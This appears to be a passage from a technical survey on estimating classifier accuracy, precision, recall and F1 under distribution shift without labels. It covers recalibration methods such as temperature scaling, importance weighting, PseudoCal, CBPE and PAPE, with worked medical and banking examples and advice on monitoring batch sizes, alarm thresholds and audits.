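The class-specific parameters also let MOVAL estimate measures other than accuracy. They reduced the average error in estimating recall from 20.4 to 15.0 points in the three classification tasks. The improvement was larger for outlining organs and lesions in magnetic resonance images, where most pixels are background. The usual measure for this task is the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of marked pixels that are correct. The average error in estimating F1 for three-dimensional images fell from 15.4 to 4.7 points, but most of these tests used synthetic shifts. For brain lesions on 12 unfamiliar scanners, even the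 ensemble was off by 25.5 points.

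## Recalibrating for shifted data without its labels

Developers who use AC, DoC-Feat or ATC often calibrate the classifier on source data first, but studies disagree on how much this improves the accuracy estimates. Even perfect source calibration doesn't remove the error that arises when the calibration curve changes between source and target. Some methods therefore use unlabeled target data, or labeled data made to resemble it, to calibrate the classifier for the target.

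### The dispute over source calibration

Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling on source data reduced AC's error in all 20 of their combinations of dataset and shift, by between 27% and 70%. On ImageNet's natural shifts, the error fell from 18.1 to 6.0 points.

Białek and colleagues cite the opposite result from Guillory and colleagues, who compared ten methods on natural shifts, including AC with temperature scaling. Only DoC, DoC-Feat and the entropy version of DoC beat plain AC. Scaling therefore did not help, but Guillory and colleagues give no error for scaled AC, so it may have been only slightly worse. On held-out corruptions, they report that every method beat plain AC except one based on predicting image rotation. If that comparison included scaled AC, scaling helped there.

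The results probably disagree mainly because the networks differed. AC and DoC-Feat always differ by exactly the source confidence gap, so the average size of that gap is at least the difference between their average errors.

| | Guillory and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 12 pretrained networks | A pretrained network, trained on ImageNet for ten more epochs |
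| Natural shifts | Three versions of ImageNet-V2, video frames, drawings, renditions | Three versions of ImageNet-V2, drawings |
| Error of AC, unscaled (points) | 9.2 | 18.1 |
| Error of DoC-Feat, unscaled (points) | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Error of AC, scaled (points) | No lower than 9.2 | 6.0 |

Scaling had far more to correct for Garg and colleagues, whose source gap averaged at least 10 points, than in the other study, where the errors suggest a gap of only 2 or 3 points. They had replaced the last layer of a pretrained network with random weights before training the network further, which may have left it much more overconfident.

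Scaling has a second benefit. DoC-Feat already subtracts the source gap, but scaling still reduced its error on ImageNet's corruptions from 13.6 to 7.9 points, probably because a higher temperature makes an overconfident network's confidence change more under a shift. Suppose the two logits of a two-class network typically differ by 6 on source data and by 4 on target data. Its confidence falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. With a temperature of 2, the differences become 3 and 2, and confidence falls from 95.3% to 88.1%.

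The choice of test sets does not explain the disagreement. Garg and colleagues also trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on artistic renditions, drawings and new photographs. Scaling reduced AC's error on these test sets from 22.1 to 8.6 points.

The objective for choosing the temperature may matter more. Guillory and colleagues maximized the likelihood of the source labels, which does not guarantee that mean confidence equals accuracy. For a two-class network, let m be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit. Setting the derivative of the average −log p with respect to 1/T to zero gives

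E_s[m · (S − C)] = 0

AC needs E_s[S − C] = 0 instead. The likelihood gives more weight to predictions with a large m, so it can leave a confidence gap or even widen it, as in this invented example:

| Half of the predictions | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 | 65% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| m = 3 | 99% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Average | 82% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

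The best temperature is about 0.95, because the most confident predictions are not confident enough. This temperature raises all confidences, and the gap grows from 2.2 to 3.1 points. It is unknown whether this happened in the ImageNet study. Garg and colleagues name the software they used to fit the temperature but not its objective, so the two studies may have used different objectives.

A developer using AC can avoid the problem by choosing the temperature that makes mean confidence equal to source accuracy. If the two are already close, as they seem to have been for the networks of Guillory and colleagues, scaling helps little.

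### Weighting the source data

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can correct for a change in the calibration curve by giving more weight to the labeled source examples that are more common in the target data. Let ℓ be a loss that measures how well a calibration map fits one labeled example, such as (S − C)², where S is the confidence after recalibration. One chooses the map, for instance a temperature, that minimizes

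E_s[w(X) · ℓ(X, Y)], with w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states as a theorem that the average loss on the source data, weighted by w, equals the average loss on the target data. Developers who know w can therefore minimize the target loss without target labels. The same reweighting underlies the multicalibration guarantee.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate w with a second classifier, called a discriminator:

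1. Mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, and train the discriminator to estimate the probability g(x) that an input x came from the source data.
2. Convert this probability into a weight, w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1.
3. Fit the calibration map on labeled source examples, multiplying the loss of each example by its weight.

In the earlier scanner example, the network was right on all of the new scanner's patches with confidence 0.9 but on only 80% of the old scanner's patches with that confidence. Suppose the source data has 1,000 patches with confidence 0.9, and at another hospital 80% of the patches with that confidence come from the old scanner.

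| | New scanner | Old scanner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source patches | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct predictions | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Share of target patches | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Discriminator's output g | 0.71 | 0.38 | |
| Weight | 0.4 | 1.6 | |
| Weighted patches | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weighted correct predictions | 200 | 640 | 840 |

The weighted share of correct predictions is 84%, so the calibration map replaces the confidence of 0.9 with 0.84, the true accuracy at this hospital. Without the weights, the confidence would stay at 0.9.

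The weights change the result only if they differ between inputs with the same confidence. If they depend on confidence alone, the method reduces to the binned version of AC that Garg and colleagues tested, which did poorly on unseen subgroups. The discriminator therefore needs as input the image, or at least features of it that indicate which patches the network gets wrong.

One could also skip calibration and estimate accuracy as the weighted share of correct source predictions, which is 84% here too. But calibration makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the weights. If the discriminator doubled the weight of every patch with confidence 0.9, the weighted share of correct predictions at that level would still be 84%, and the calibrated estimate takes the frequency of that level from the unlabeled target data rather than from the weights.

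### When the weights fail

If some target inputs could never occur in the source data, no weighting of source examples can represent them. For example, if 30% of a target hospital's patches have a stain that never occurs in the source data, the true weights average only 0.7 over the source data, because they cover only 70% of the target distribution. An average weight well below 1 is a warning sign, but an average near 1 does not prove that the estimated weights are right.

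If all the patches have the new stain, a good discriminator gives every source patch a weight near zero. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would hide this, and the result could look like an ordinary calibration.

Even if every target input can occur in the source data, a few examples can dominate the fit. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 labeled source patches come from a scanner that supplies half of the target patches. Each of those 10 patches gets a weight of 50, so misclassifying one lowers the weighted accuracy by five points. A common measure of the effective number of examples, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 1,000 to about 40.

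The discriminator also has to be very precise for such patches. If it outputs 0.01 instead of the correct value of about 0.02, the weight doubles to about 100. Capping the weights reduces this instability but introduces bias. With a cap of 10, the rare scanner would make up a sixth of the weighted data instead of half.

Park and colleagues analyze the effect of estimation errors under the assumption that no true weight exceeds a limit U. For the confidence of the predicted class, and with ŵ for the estimated weights, their bound is

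target calibration error ≤ E_s[(ŵ(X) + ½) · (S − C)²] + (1 + U)⁴ · e

Here calibration error is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, and e is the discriminator's mean squared error minus the lowest possible value. When U = 10, the factor (1 + U)⁴ is 14,641, so e = 0.0001 is enough to push the bound above 1, the highest possible calibration error.

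The bound is more useful as a guide to what to minimize, but the added ½ gives ordinary source examples a third of the total weight. In the scanner example, minimizing the first term would therefore give a confidence of 0.86 instead of 0.84.

To keep the weights small, Park and colleagues also train a feature map, a part of a network that turns inputs into features, so that source and target examples are hard to tell apart. They present this as a heuristic, and it can fail if the features discard a difference that affects accuracy. If the features no longer show which scanner produced a patch, every weight in the example becomes 1, which removes the correction and returns the calibrated confidence to 0.9.

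### Tests of weighted calibration

Park and colleagues report better calibration under covariate shift than existing methods. Wang and colleagues designed TransCal, also from 2020, to recalibrate networks adapted to a new domain, because such adaptation can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. TransCal uses importance weights to estimate the calibration error on the target data and minimizes that estimate. According to Moreo, this estimate has lower bias and variance than the one used by Park and colleagues.

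Moreo tested both methods in his covariate-shift experiments with language models that classify reviews. Neither method had a better average rank for calibration error than Platt scaling, an ordinary calibration method fitted on source data. But both consistently beat it when the models were trained on Yelp business reviews and applied to movie reviews. This was probably the largest shift, since the others were either between sets of movie reviews or from movie reviews to Yelp, where classification seemed easier.

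Moreo also turned the calibrated probabilities into accuracy estimates. The table gives their mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over his published results. The "unweighted" column shows the error when probabilities are averaged without correcting for the shift.

| Models trained on | Assuming unchanged accuracy | ATC | Unweighted | Park and colleagues | TransCal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
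| Business reviews | 8.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Movie reviews | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

For models trained on business reviews, the weighted methods were slightly better than assuming unchanged accuracy but much worse than ATC or the unweighted probabilities. For models trained on movie reviews, the weighted methods were worse than every alternative in the table.

Better calibration did not reliably lead to better accuracy estimates. TransCal ranked better on average for calibration error than Park and colleagues' method, but its accuracy estimates were worse. Its probabilities gave the best estimates of the share of positive reviews, however. Moreo suspects that these probabilities are right on average over a whole dataset but not within the reviews predicted to be positive or within those predicted to be negative. For example, if the probability of a positive review is 10 points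 too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second, and the groups are equally large, the estimated share of positive reviews is exact but the accuracy estimate is 10 points too high.

In other cases, good calibration and good accuracy estimates occurred together. The two methods with the lowest calibration errors were adapted from DoC and the unweighted averaging method, which had also done well at estimating accuracy.

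The experiment was a hard test for importance weighting. Each test sample had only 250 reviews, and the conversion to accuracy calibrates the two predicted classes separately, so each set of weights came from about 125 target reviews on average. Many samples also consisted mostly of reviews from the source website, for which the ideal weights are close to 1 and estimated weights mainly add noise. A hospital with 50,000 unlabeled patches would have far more data for estimating the weights, but images also have many features that the discriminator cannot safely ignore.

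Białek and colleagues report a more favorable result on tabular census data, which has few features. Their monitoring method, PAPE, uses weighted calibration and estimated accuracy with about a tenth less error than its unweighted counterpart. They expect such methods to work best on low-dimensional data.

### Calibrating on altered source data

Another approach is to fit the calibration map on labeled data that resemble the target, which avoids estimating density ratios. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed adding noise of different strengths to labeled validation images and calibrating on all of them together. This requires extra runs of the classifier but no target data. It assumes that the noise affects confidence and accuracy in much the same way as the real shift.

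A single temperature for all noise levels is a compromise, for example between clean images, on which a network might have 90% accuracy, and noisy ones, on which it might have 50%.

| | Clean images | Noisy images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| AC before calibration | 92% | 75% |
| AC after calibration on both sets | 82% | 58% |
| DoC-Feat after calibration on both sets | 90% | 66% |

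The calibration reduces the average gap over the two sets to zero. AC's error falls from 25 to 8 points on the noisy images but rises from 2 to 8 points on the clean ones. Roschewitz and colleagues often found the same trade-off.

DoC-Feat should not be combined with this kind of calibration. After calibration, the network is underconfident by 8 points on clean source images, so DoC-Feat adds 8 points to every estimate and undoes part of the correction on noisy images.

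The DoC regression also uses altered source data, but it learns how the gap changes as confidence falls instead of choosing one compromise. Like the regression, calibration on noisy images is probably less reliable for networks trained on synthetic alterations, because such a network may be only slightly overconfident on the noisy images but very overconfident at a new hospital.

### Calibrating on several domains

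Multi-domain temperature scaling, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses labeled data from several real sources, such as different hospitals. It fits a temperature for each source, then fits a regression that predicts the temperature from an input's features. The regression gives each new input its own temperature, so the correction can grow with the shift.

For example, suppose the only relevant feature is the darkness of the stain, and three hospitals have the following values:

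| Hospital | Stain darkness | Fitted temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 2.1 |

The temperatures lie on the line T = 0.9 + 0.3 · darkness, so patches with a darkness of 3 at a fourth hospital get a temperature of 1.8. This is reasonable if darkness is related to overconfidence in the same way at that hospital. For a darkness of 10, the line gives 3.9, but no labeled data support that value.

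The method's main drawback is that it needs labeled data from several hospitals. With only three hospitals, many different features could explain the fitted temperatures equally well, no matter how many patches each hospital supplies. Before using the method to estimate accuracy, a developer can leave out one hospital at a time, predict its temperatures from the others, and compare AC with the true accuracy at that hospital. This tests the accuracy estimate itself, not just the ECE.

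Separate temperatures can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so they can change ATC's estimate even for a two-class network, which a single temperature cannot do.

### Calibrating on synthetic target data

PseudoCal, by Hu and colleagues, creates labeled examples from the unlabeled target inputs. It blends pairs of target images that the network assigns to different classes, giving one image more weight, and labels each blend with the class predicted for that image. It then runs the network on the blends and fits a temperature to the results. The method requires no source data, so a hospital can use it when it has the classifier but cannot get the developer's patient records.

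The network's own predictions supply the labels for the blends, so many of the labels may be wrong. The method does not require correct labels, but it does assume that confidence relates to mistakes in a similar way on the blends and on the real target images. Images near the boundary between two classes support this assumption, because the network is likely to misclassify them and blending them with other images easily changes its prediction.

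PseudoCal can miss confident mistakes. If a network confidently mistakes every dog for a cat, it labels blended images that are mostly dog as "cat" and will probably predict "cat" for them again. PseudoCal then counts these predictions as correct, so they do not lead it to lower the network's confidence.

The accuracy estimate also depends on the blending strength. If 99% of each blend comes from the dominant image, the network will nearly always repeat its earlier prediction, so its apparent accuracy on the blends will be close to 100%. If the shares are nearly equal, the prediction will often follow the other image, and the apparent accuracy will be much lower. Setting the temperature so that mean confidence matches this apparent accuracy will tend to move AC on the real images in the same direction. A blending strength that gave a low ECE on one labeled benchmark may therefore give a poor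 accuracy estimate at a hospital where the network makes a different kind of mistake.

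## Estimating performance in deployed systems

A hospital that uses a classifier every day needs a new performance estimate every week or month, based on the patients seen in that period. The hospital may also care less about accuracy than about how many ill patients the classifier misses. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) and PAPE, a version that adapts to covariate shift, extend average confidence to this setting.

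### Late labels and ambiguous alarms

A bank usually learns that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. In medicine, the outcome can take months or years. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. The usual substitute for measuring accuracy is to monitor the inputs for changes, which can raise false alarms or miss real drops in accuracy.

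The first problem is false alarms. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. A monitor on the classifiers' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and a monitor on the logits in 52%. The shift in the mean predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score worsened. Signals from the representations predicted this no better than using the average worsening in the other tests, although one of them best predicted losses in F1.

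The second problem is that monitors can miss failures. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No monitor of the unlabeled data gave a reliable signal. An alarm based on labels went off soon after the decline began when labels arrived immediately, and several steps later when they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

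### The expected confusion matrix

For a two-class model, the confusion matrix has four counts. True positives (TP) are ill patients the model predicts to be ill, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it predicts to be healthy. False positives (FP) and true negatives (TN) are the corresponding counts for healthy patients. CBPE, which Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe in full, estimates these counts without labels:

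1. Fit a calibration map on labeled reference data, which the model did not train on.
2. Use the map to convert each current score into a probability p that the patient is ill.
3. If the model predicts "ill", add p to the true positives and 1 − p to the false positives. If it predicts "healthy", add p to the false negatives and 1 − p to the true negatives.
4. Compute the desired measures from the four sums.

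The table follows a batch of six invented patients. The model predicts "ill" when its raw score is at least 0.5.

| Raw score | Calibrated probability | Prediction | TP | FP | FN | TN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | Ill | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| 0.88 | 0.80 | Ill | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| 0.62 | 0.70 | Ill | 0.70 | 0.30 | | |
| 0.48 | 0.55 | Healthy | | | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | Healthy | | | 0.15 | 0.85 |
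| 0.04 | 0.10 | Healthy | | | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 3.20 | | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.20 |

The estimates are:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / n = 4.6 / 6 = 77%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2.4 / 3 = 80%
- Recall ≈ TP / (TP + FN) = 2.4 / 3.2 = 75%
- F1 ≈ 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4.8 / 6.2 = 77%

The fourth patient's calibrated probability of illness is 55%, but CBPE keeps the model's prediction of "healthy" because the hospital acted on it. This prediction has only a 45% chance of being correct. If calibration moves many scores across the cut-off, CBPE can estimate an accuracy below 50%, although NannyML's manual page *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* states that it can't.

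### Why recall and F1 are only approximate

The denominators of accuracy (six patients) and precision (three "ill" predictions) are known. Recall divides by the number of ill patients, which is uncertain, so dividing the expected counts generally doesn't give the expected recall. Suppose a batch has two certain true positives and either zero or two false negatives, with equal probability. Recall is then 100% or 50%, so its expected value is 75%, but the expected counts give 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%.

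To get the exact value, Kivimäki and colleagues treat the true positives and the false negatives as two independent Poisson binomial counts. They go through every combination of the two, multiply the probabilities, and add up those that lead to the same recall. This gives the whole distribution of recall, and therefore an interval as well. For the six patients the expected recall is 77.2% instead of 75%, and the expected F1 is 76.6% instead of 77.4%. (If a batch has no ill patients, recall is undefined, and they set it to zero.)

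They prove that the difference shrinks to zero as the batch grows, provided that each kind of prediction makes up at least a fixed share of the batch and the variances of both counts keep growing. In simulations with randomly chosen score distributions, the average difference was below 0.1 percentage points for batches of 100 predictions. They recommend the full distribution for small batches and the simple ratio for batches of about 500 or more, unless the user wants an interval.

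### Calibration for each predicted class

Calibration-in-the-large is enough for an unbiased accuracy estimate, but not for precision or recall. Suppose a model predicts "ill" for 500 patients, giving each a 0.8 probability of illness, and "healthy" for 500 others, giving each a 0.2 probability. In reality, 70% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill.

| Measure | CBPE's estimate | True value |
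| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 70% |
| Recall | 80% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 80% | 77.8% |

The model overestimates the probability of illness by 10 percentage points in both groups, so it is overconfident when it predicts "ill" and underconfident when it predicts "healthy". These errors cancel in the accuracy estimate. Every prediction has confidence 0.8 and 80% of them are correct, so the model meets the definition of full calibration for confidence. CBPE can estimate the four counts correctly only if the mean predicted probability of illness is right among the "ill" predictions and, separately, among the "healthy" ones.

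Kivimäki and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the probability of illness is calibrated at every score. They prove that calibration also holds within each predicted class if a given score always leads to the same prediction, as it does with a single cut-off. A hospital that used a lower cut-off for older patients would break this condition, because a score of 0.4 could then lead to either prediction, and the patients given each prediction could have different risks.

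CBPE can also estimate the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It does this by computing an expected confusion matrix at many cut-offs, so the calibrated probabilities have to be right above and below each cut-off.

### How CBPE performed on shifted tabular data

Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of distribution shifts in tabular data. They trained an XGBoost model on each and drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases from the shifted test data. The table shows four of the eight datasets, and its last four columns give the average estimation error in percentage points.

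| Shifted dataset | Calibration error | True accuracy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSISTments (online learning) | 31.9% | 58.6% | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 26.2 |
| Hypertension | 14.8% | 60.4% | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Income | 5.7% | 81.3% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Unemployment | 0.1% | 96.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but a companion table in the same format contains negative values. The figures are apparently averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the error on a typical batch is larger.

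On ASSISTments, accuracy fell from 94% before the shift to 59% after it, but CBPE still estimated about 90%. Its recall estimate was right only because the model predicted the positive class for nearly every positive case, whatever its probabilities. On the hypertension data, the precision estimate was off by 11 points and the recall estimate by 6, but the F1 estimate was almost exact, so a user who monitored only F1 would have missed both errors.

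CBPE did much better in a simulation with pure covariate shift, which resembled the earlier ring experiment but used up to 1,000 features. With 1,000 features, the accuracy of an XGBoost model fell from 83.3% to 74.6%, and CBPE's average error after the shift was 1.7 points. Calibration can therefore hold with many features too, at least when the classes follow a simple geometric rule and the model has 60,000 training examples.

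### PAPE

CBPE fits its calibration map once, so it fails when a shift changes the calibration curve. At NeurIPS 2025, Białek and colleagues presented probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE) to correct this under covariate shift. For each new batch, PAPE refits the map on weighted reference data, much as Park and colleagues do, and then applies CBPE with the new map. Each reference example has weight (n_s / n_t) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of reference and current inputs and h(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is a current input.

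NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels* illustrates the difference with a bank's model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. Among applicants with a predicted probability of 0.2, half are women, of whom 4% default, and half are men, of whom 36% default, so the score is calibrated overall. If only women apply, PAPE gives women a weight of 2 and men a weight of 0, and replaces 0.2 with 0.04.

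| Change in applicants | CBPE | PAPE | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher incomes | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Only women | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| Both | 76% | 87% | 87% |

PAPE is exact here because the example uses the true input distributions instead of estimated weights.

The published tests use LightGBM models for both the discriminator and the calibration map. The map can be any regression model, even one that changes the order of the scores, because PAPE uses it only for estimation and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

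### The census experiments

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on five prediction tasks from US census data, such as income and employment, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016, and estimated performance on 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. Excluding small datasets and models worse than chance left 959 combinations of model and dataset, with 36,557 batches.

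Each absolute error is divided by the standard error of the measure so that results from different models can be combined. The standard error is how much the measure varies by chance between reference samples of 2,000. For a model with 80% accuracy, a normalized error of 1 corresponds to about 0.9 points. If performance never changed, always reporting the reference value would give a normalized error of about 0.8.

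| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming unchanged performance | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| COT | 2.10 | | |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Reverse testing trains a second model on current inputs, with the first model's predictions as labels, and measures the second model's performance on the reference data. Importance weighting applies the same weights as PAPE, but directly to the reference predictions and their labels.

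PAPE did best on all three measures. Its average advantage over CBPE was small, about 0.1 points of accuracy for a model with 80% accuracy. The advantage was larger in root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors. For accuracy, this error was 1.28 for PAPE and 1.75 for CBPE. PAPE's advantage was clearest when performance had changed a lot. When performance had changed by less than two standard errors, it was accurate enough to assume that it had not changed.

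The comparison on F1 and AUROC is less fair to ATC and DoC, which were designed to estimate accuracy. Białek and colleagues adapted ATC to F1 by setting the threshold so that the share of reference scores above it equals the F1, although F1 is not a share of predictions.

Three of PAPE's four authors and two of the CBPE paper's four work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software. Their commercial interest in the results makes independent tests especially valuable.

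### When the label for a given input changes

PAPE assumes covariate shift. Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 10% to 25% among applicants whom the bank's model predicts will repay, while the applicants' incomes and other recorded features stay the same. The discriminator finds no difference, all the weights stay near 1, and PAPE still estimates that 90% of these predictions are correct when only 75% are.

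In fraud detection, criminals try to cause this kind of change by making fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones. Solozobov added artificial shifts to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected every shift that changed the inputs but missed the one that changed only which transactions were fraudulent. Solozobov also argues that CBPE tends to overestimate performance when calibration deteriorates, which is when users most need a correct estimate. He did not test CBPE, but the ASSISTments result fits his argument.

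Faulty data cause a related problem. If a new device records every patient's blood pressure 20 points too high, a given reading corresponds to a lower risk than before. PAPE would treat the change as an influx of patients with high blood pressure. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on performance estimation has made strong assumptions about where a change originates, and it studies settings in which population changes and data faults occur together.

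Białek and colleagues also tested PAPE on the eight TableShift datasets, where the label for a given input may change. Its normalized error in estimating accuracy was 1.52, compared with 1.79 for CBPE and 2.11 for assuming unchanged accuracy. However, they fitted the estimators on labeled examples from both the original and the shifted data. A hospital without local labels could not do this, so the result is weak evidence of how PAPE would perform there.

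### Independent tests in medicine

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct independent test of CBPE in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They used three public collections of chest X-rays, each with 112,000 to 223,000 images. For each collection, they trained separate classifiers for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, and tested them on held-out images from all three collections.

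The accuracy estimates of all methods were off by an average of 0.7 points on images from the same collection and 5 points on images from the other collections. CBPE did considerably worse on recall than on accuracy, and it failed on precision and F1. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. They had skipped CBPE's first step, calibration, and used the raw scores because temperature scaling had not conclusively helped in preliminary tests. Their result therefore shows how CBPE performs when a hospital applies it to uncalibrated scores, and a more flexible calibration map might have done better.

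Their own methods estimate the confusion matrix using separate ATC thresholds or DoC-Feat offsets for the two predicted classes, much as MOVAL does for accuracy. In the ATC version, if 60 of 100 "ill" predictions at a new hospital score above the threshold for that class, the estimated precision is 60%. The ATC version generalized best to the other collections.

Flühmann and colleagues ran two simulations in which the methods failed. In the first, they added white bars to the images so that the bars agreed with the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. When the bars agreed less often in the test images, performance fell more than the estimates did. In the second, they simulated label shift by changing the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 38% to values between 5% and 95%. Every method had large errors on at least some measures.

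Flühmann and colleagues did not test PAPE, and they used archived images that were already labelled. There is less evidence from live use, and most of it concerns other kinds of monitor. Badea and colleagues cite a study of a large real-world series of chest X-rays, in which signals from the images and outputs sometimes changed differently from the classifier's overall performance. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, hospitals still monitor radiology AI systems after the fact by comparing their outputs with labels that radiologists assign by hand.

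### Batch size

Small batches give noisy results, while large ones delay the discovery of a problem. NannyML's manual page *Chunking data* recommends batches large enough that random variation in the measure has a standard deviation below two percentage points. For accuracy a, this requires about a(1 − a) / 0.0004 predictions, which is 225 for an accuracy of 90% and 625 for 50%.

Other measures can require much larger batches than accuracy does. Precision depends only on the positive predictions, and if the true precision is 70%, the same rule requires 525 of them. A model that predicts "ill" for 5% of patients therefore needs a batch of 10,500. Recall depends only on the cases that are actually positive. In the TableShift unemployment data, these made up only 3.4% of cases before the shift, or about 17 in a batch of 500. Two standard deviations of CBPE's error were 0.7 percentage points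 for accuracy but 18 for recall.

Białek and colleagues varied the batch size from 100 to 5,000 in one census task. All methods were less accurate on small batches, and importance weighting worsened the most. It relies on similar people in the reference data and does not use the model's current predictions, so its estimate only partly reflects which people happen to be in the batch. PAPE instead averages the probabilities for the people in the batch.

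### Alarm thresholds

If performance is stable and an alarm goes off whenever a measure is more than two standard deviations from its reference value, about 5% of batches will trigger it by chance. With weekly batches, that is two or three false alarms a year for each measure. A threshold of three standard deviations reduces this to about one every seven years, but the monitor then misses smaller declines.

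The standard deviation used to set alarm thresholds has to be that of the quantity the monitor tracks. An older version of NannyML's manual page *Performance Estimation* bases its thresholds on the model's actual performance on reference data, which varies more between batches than the estimates do. In the earlier simulation with batches of 100, actual accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 points and AC had one of 1.9. Three standard deviations of actual accuracy are 9 points, so AC would have to fall by almost five of its own standard deviations to trigger an alarm.

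A statistically unusual change may be harmless in practice, so a hospital can instead set the threshold at the lowest performance it will accept. Li and colleagues suggest using MOVAL before deployment, in addition to standard validation, to check whether estimated performance meets such acceptance criteria.

### Refitting and labeled audits

PAPE refits its discriminator and calibration map for every batch, so it takes more computing time than CBPE. With either method, the developers need new reference data when they retrain the classifier, because a score of 0.8 from the new version may correspond to a different risk. If they change only the cut-off, the old calibration map remains valid and they just need to recompute the confusion matrix.

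When delayed labels arrive, the hospital can compare its past estimates with actual performance and recalibrate if the estimates were consistently too high or too low. But these labels may come from an unrepresentative group. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied intensive care data in which an outcome was known only for patients whose clinicians had ordered the relevant laboratory test. It found that when labels are missing in this way and the mix of patients also differs, correcting for only one of these problems can misrepresent performance.

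A small audit can catch large errors in PAPE's estimate if the hospital draws patients at random and finds out each one's true diagnosis. Suppose PAPE estimates 90% accuracy, but true accuracy is 75% because the risk for given inputs has changed. In an audit of 200 patients, about 150 predictions would be correct, which gives an accuracy estimate of 75% with a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap would be obvious. An audit of this size would often miss a drop from 90% to 87%, since the standard error would be about 2.4 points.

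The hospital can also combine the audit with the unlabeled data. It measures the confidence gap on the audited patients and subtracts it from AC for the whole batch, as DoC-Feat does with the source gap. This estimate is unbiased under any shift, because the gap comes from the target data. It is also more precise than the audit alone if the confidences are informative. With the figures from the earlier simulation and a large batch, 100 labels would give a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 3.0.

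The hospital should audit patients the model predicted to be ill to estimate precision, and patients it predicted to be healthy to find missed cases. If only 1% of the "healthy" predictions are wrong, however, a random audit of 200 of them has a 13% chance of finding no missed cases.
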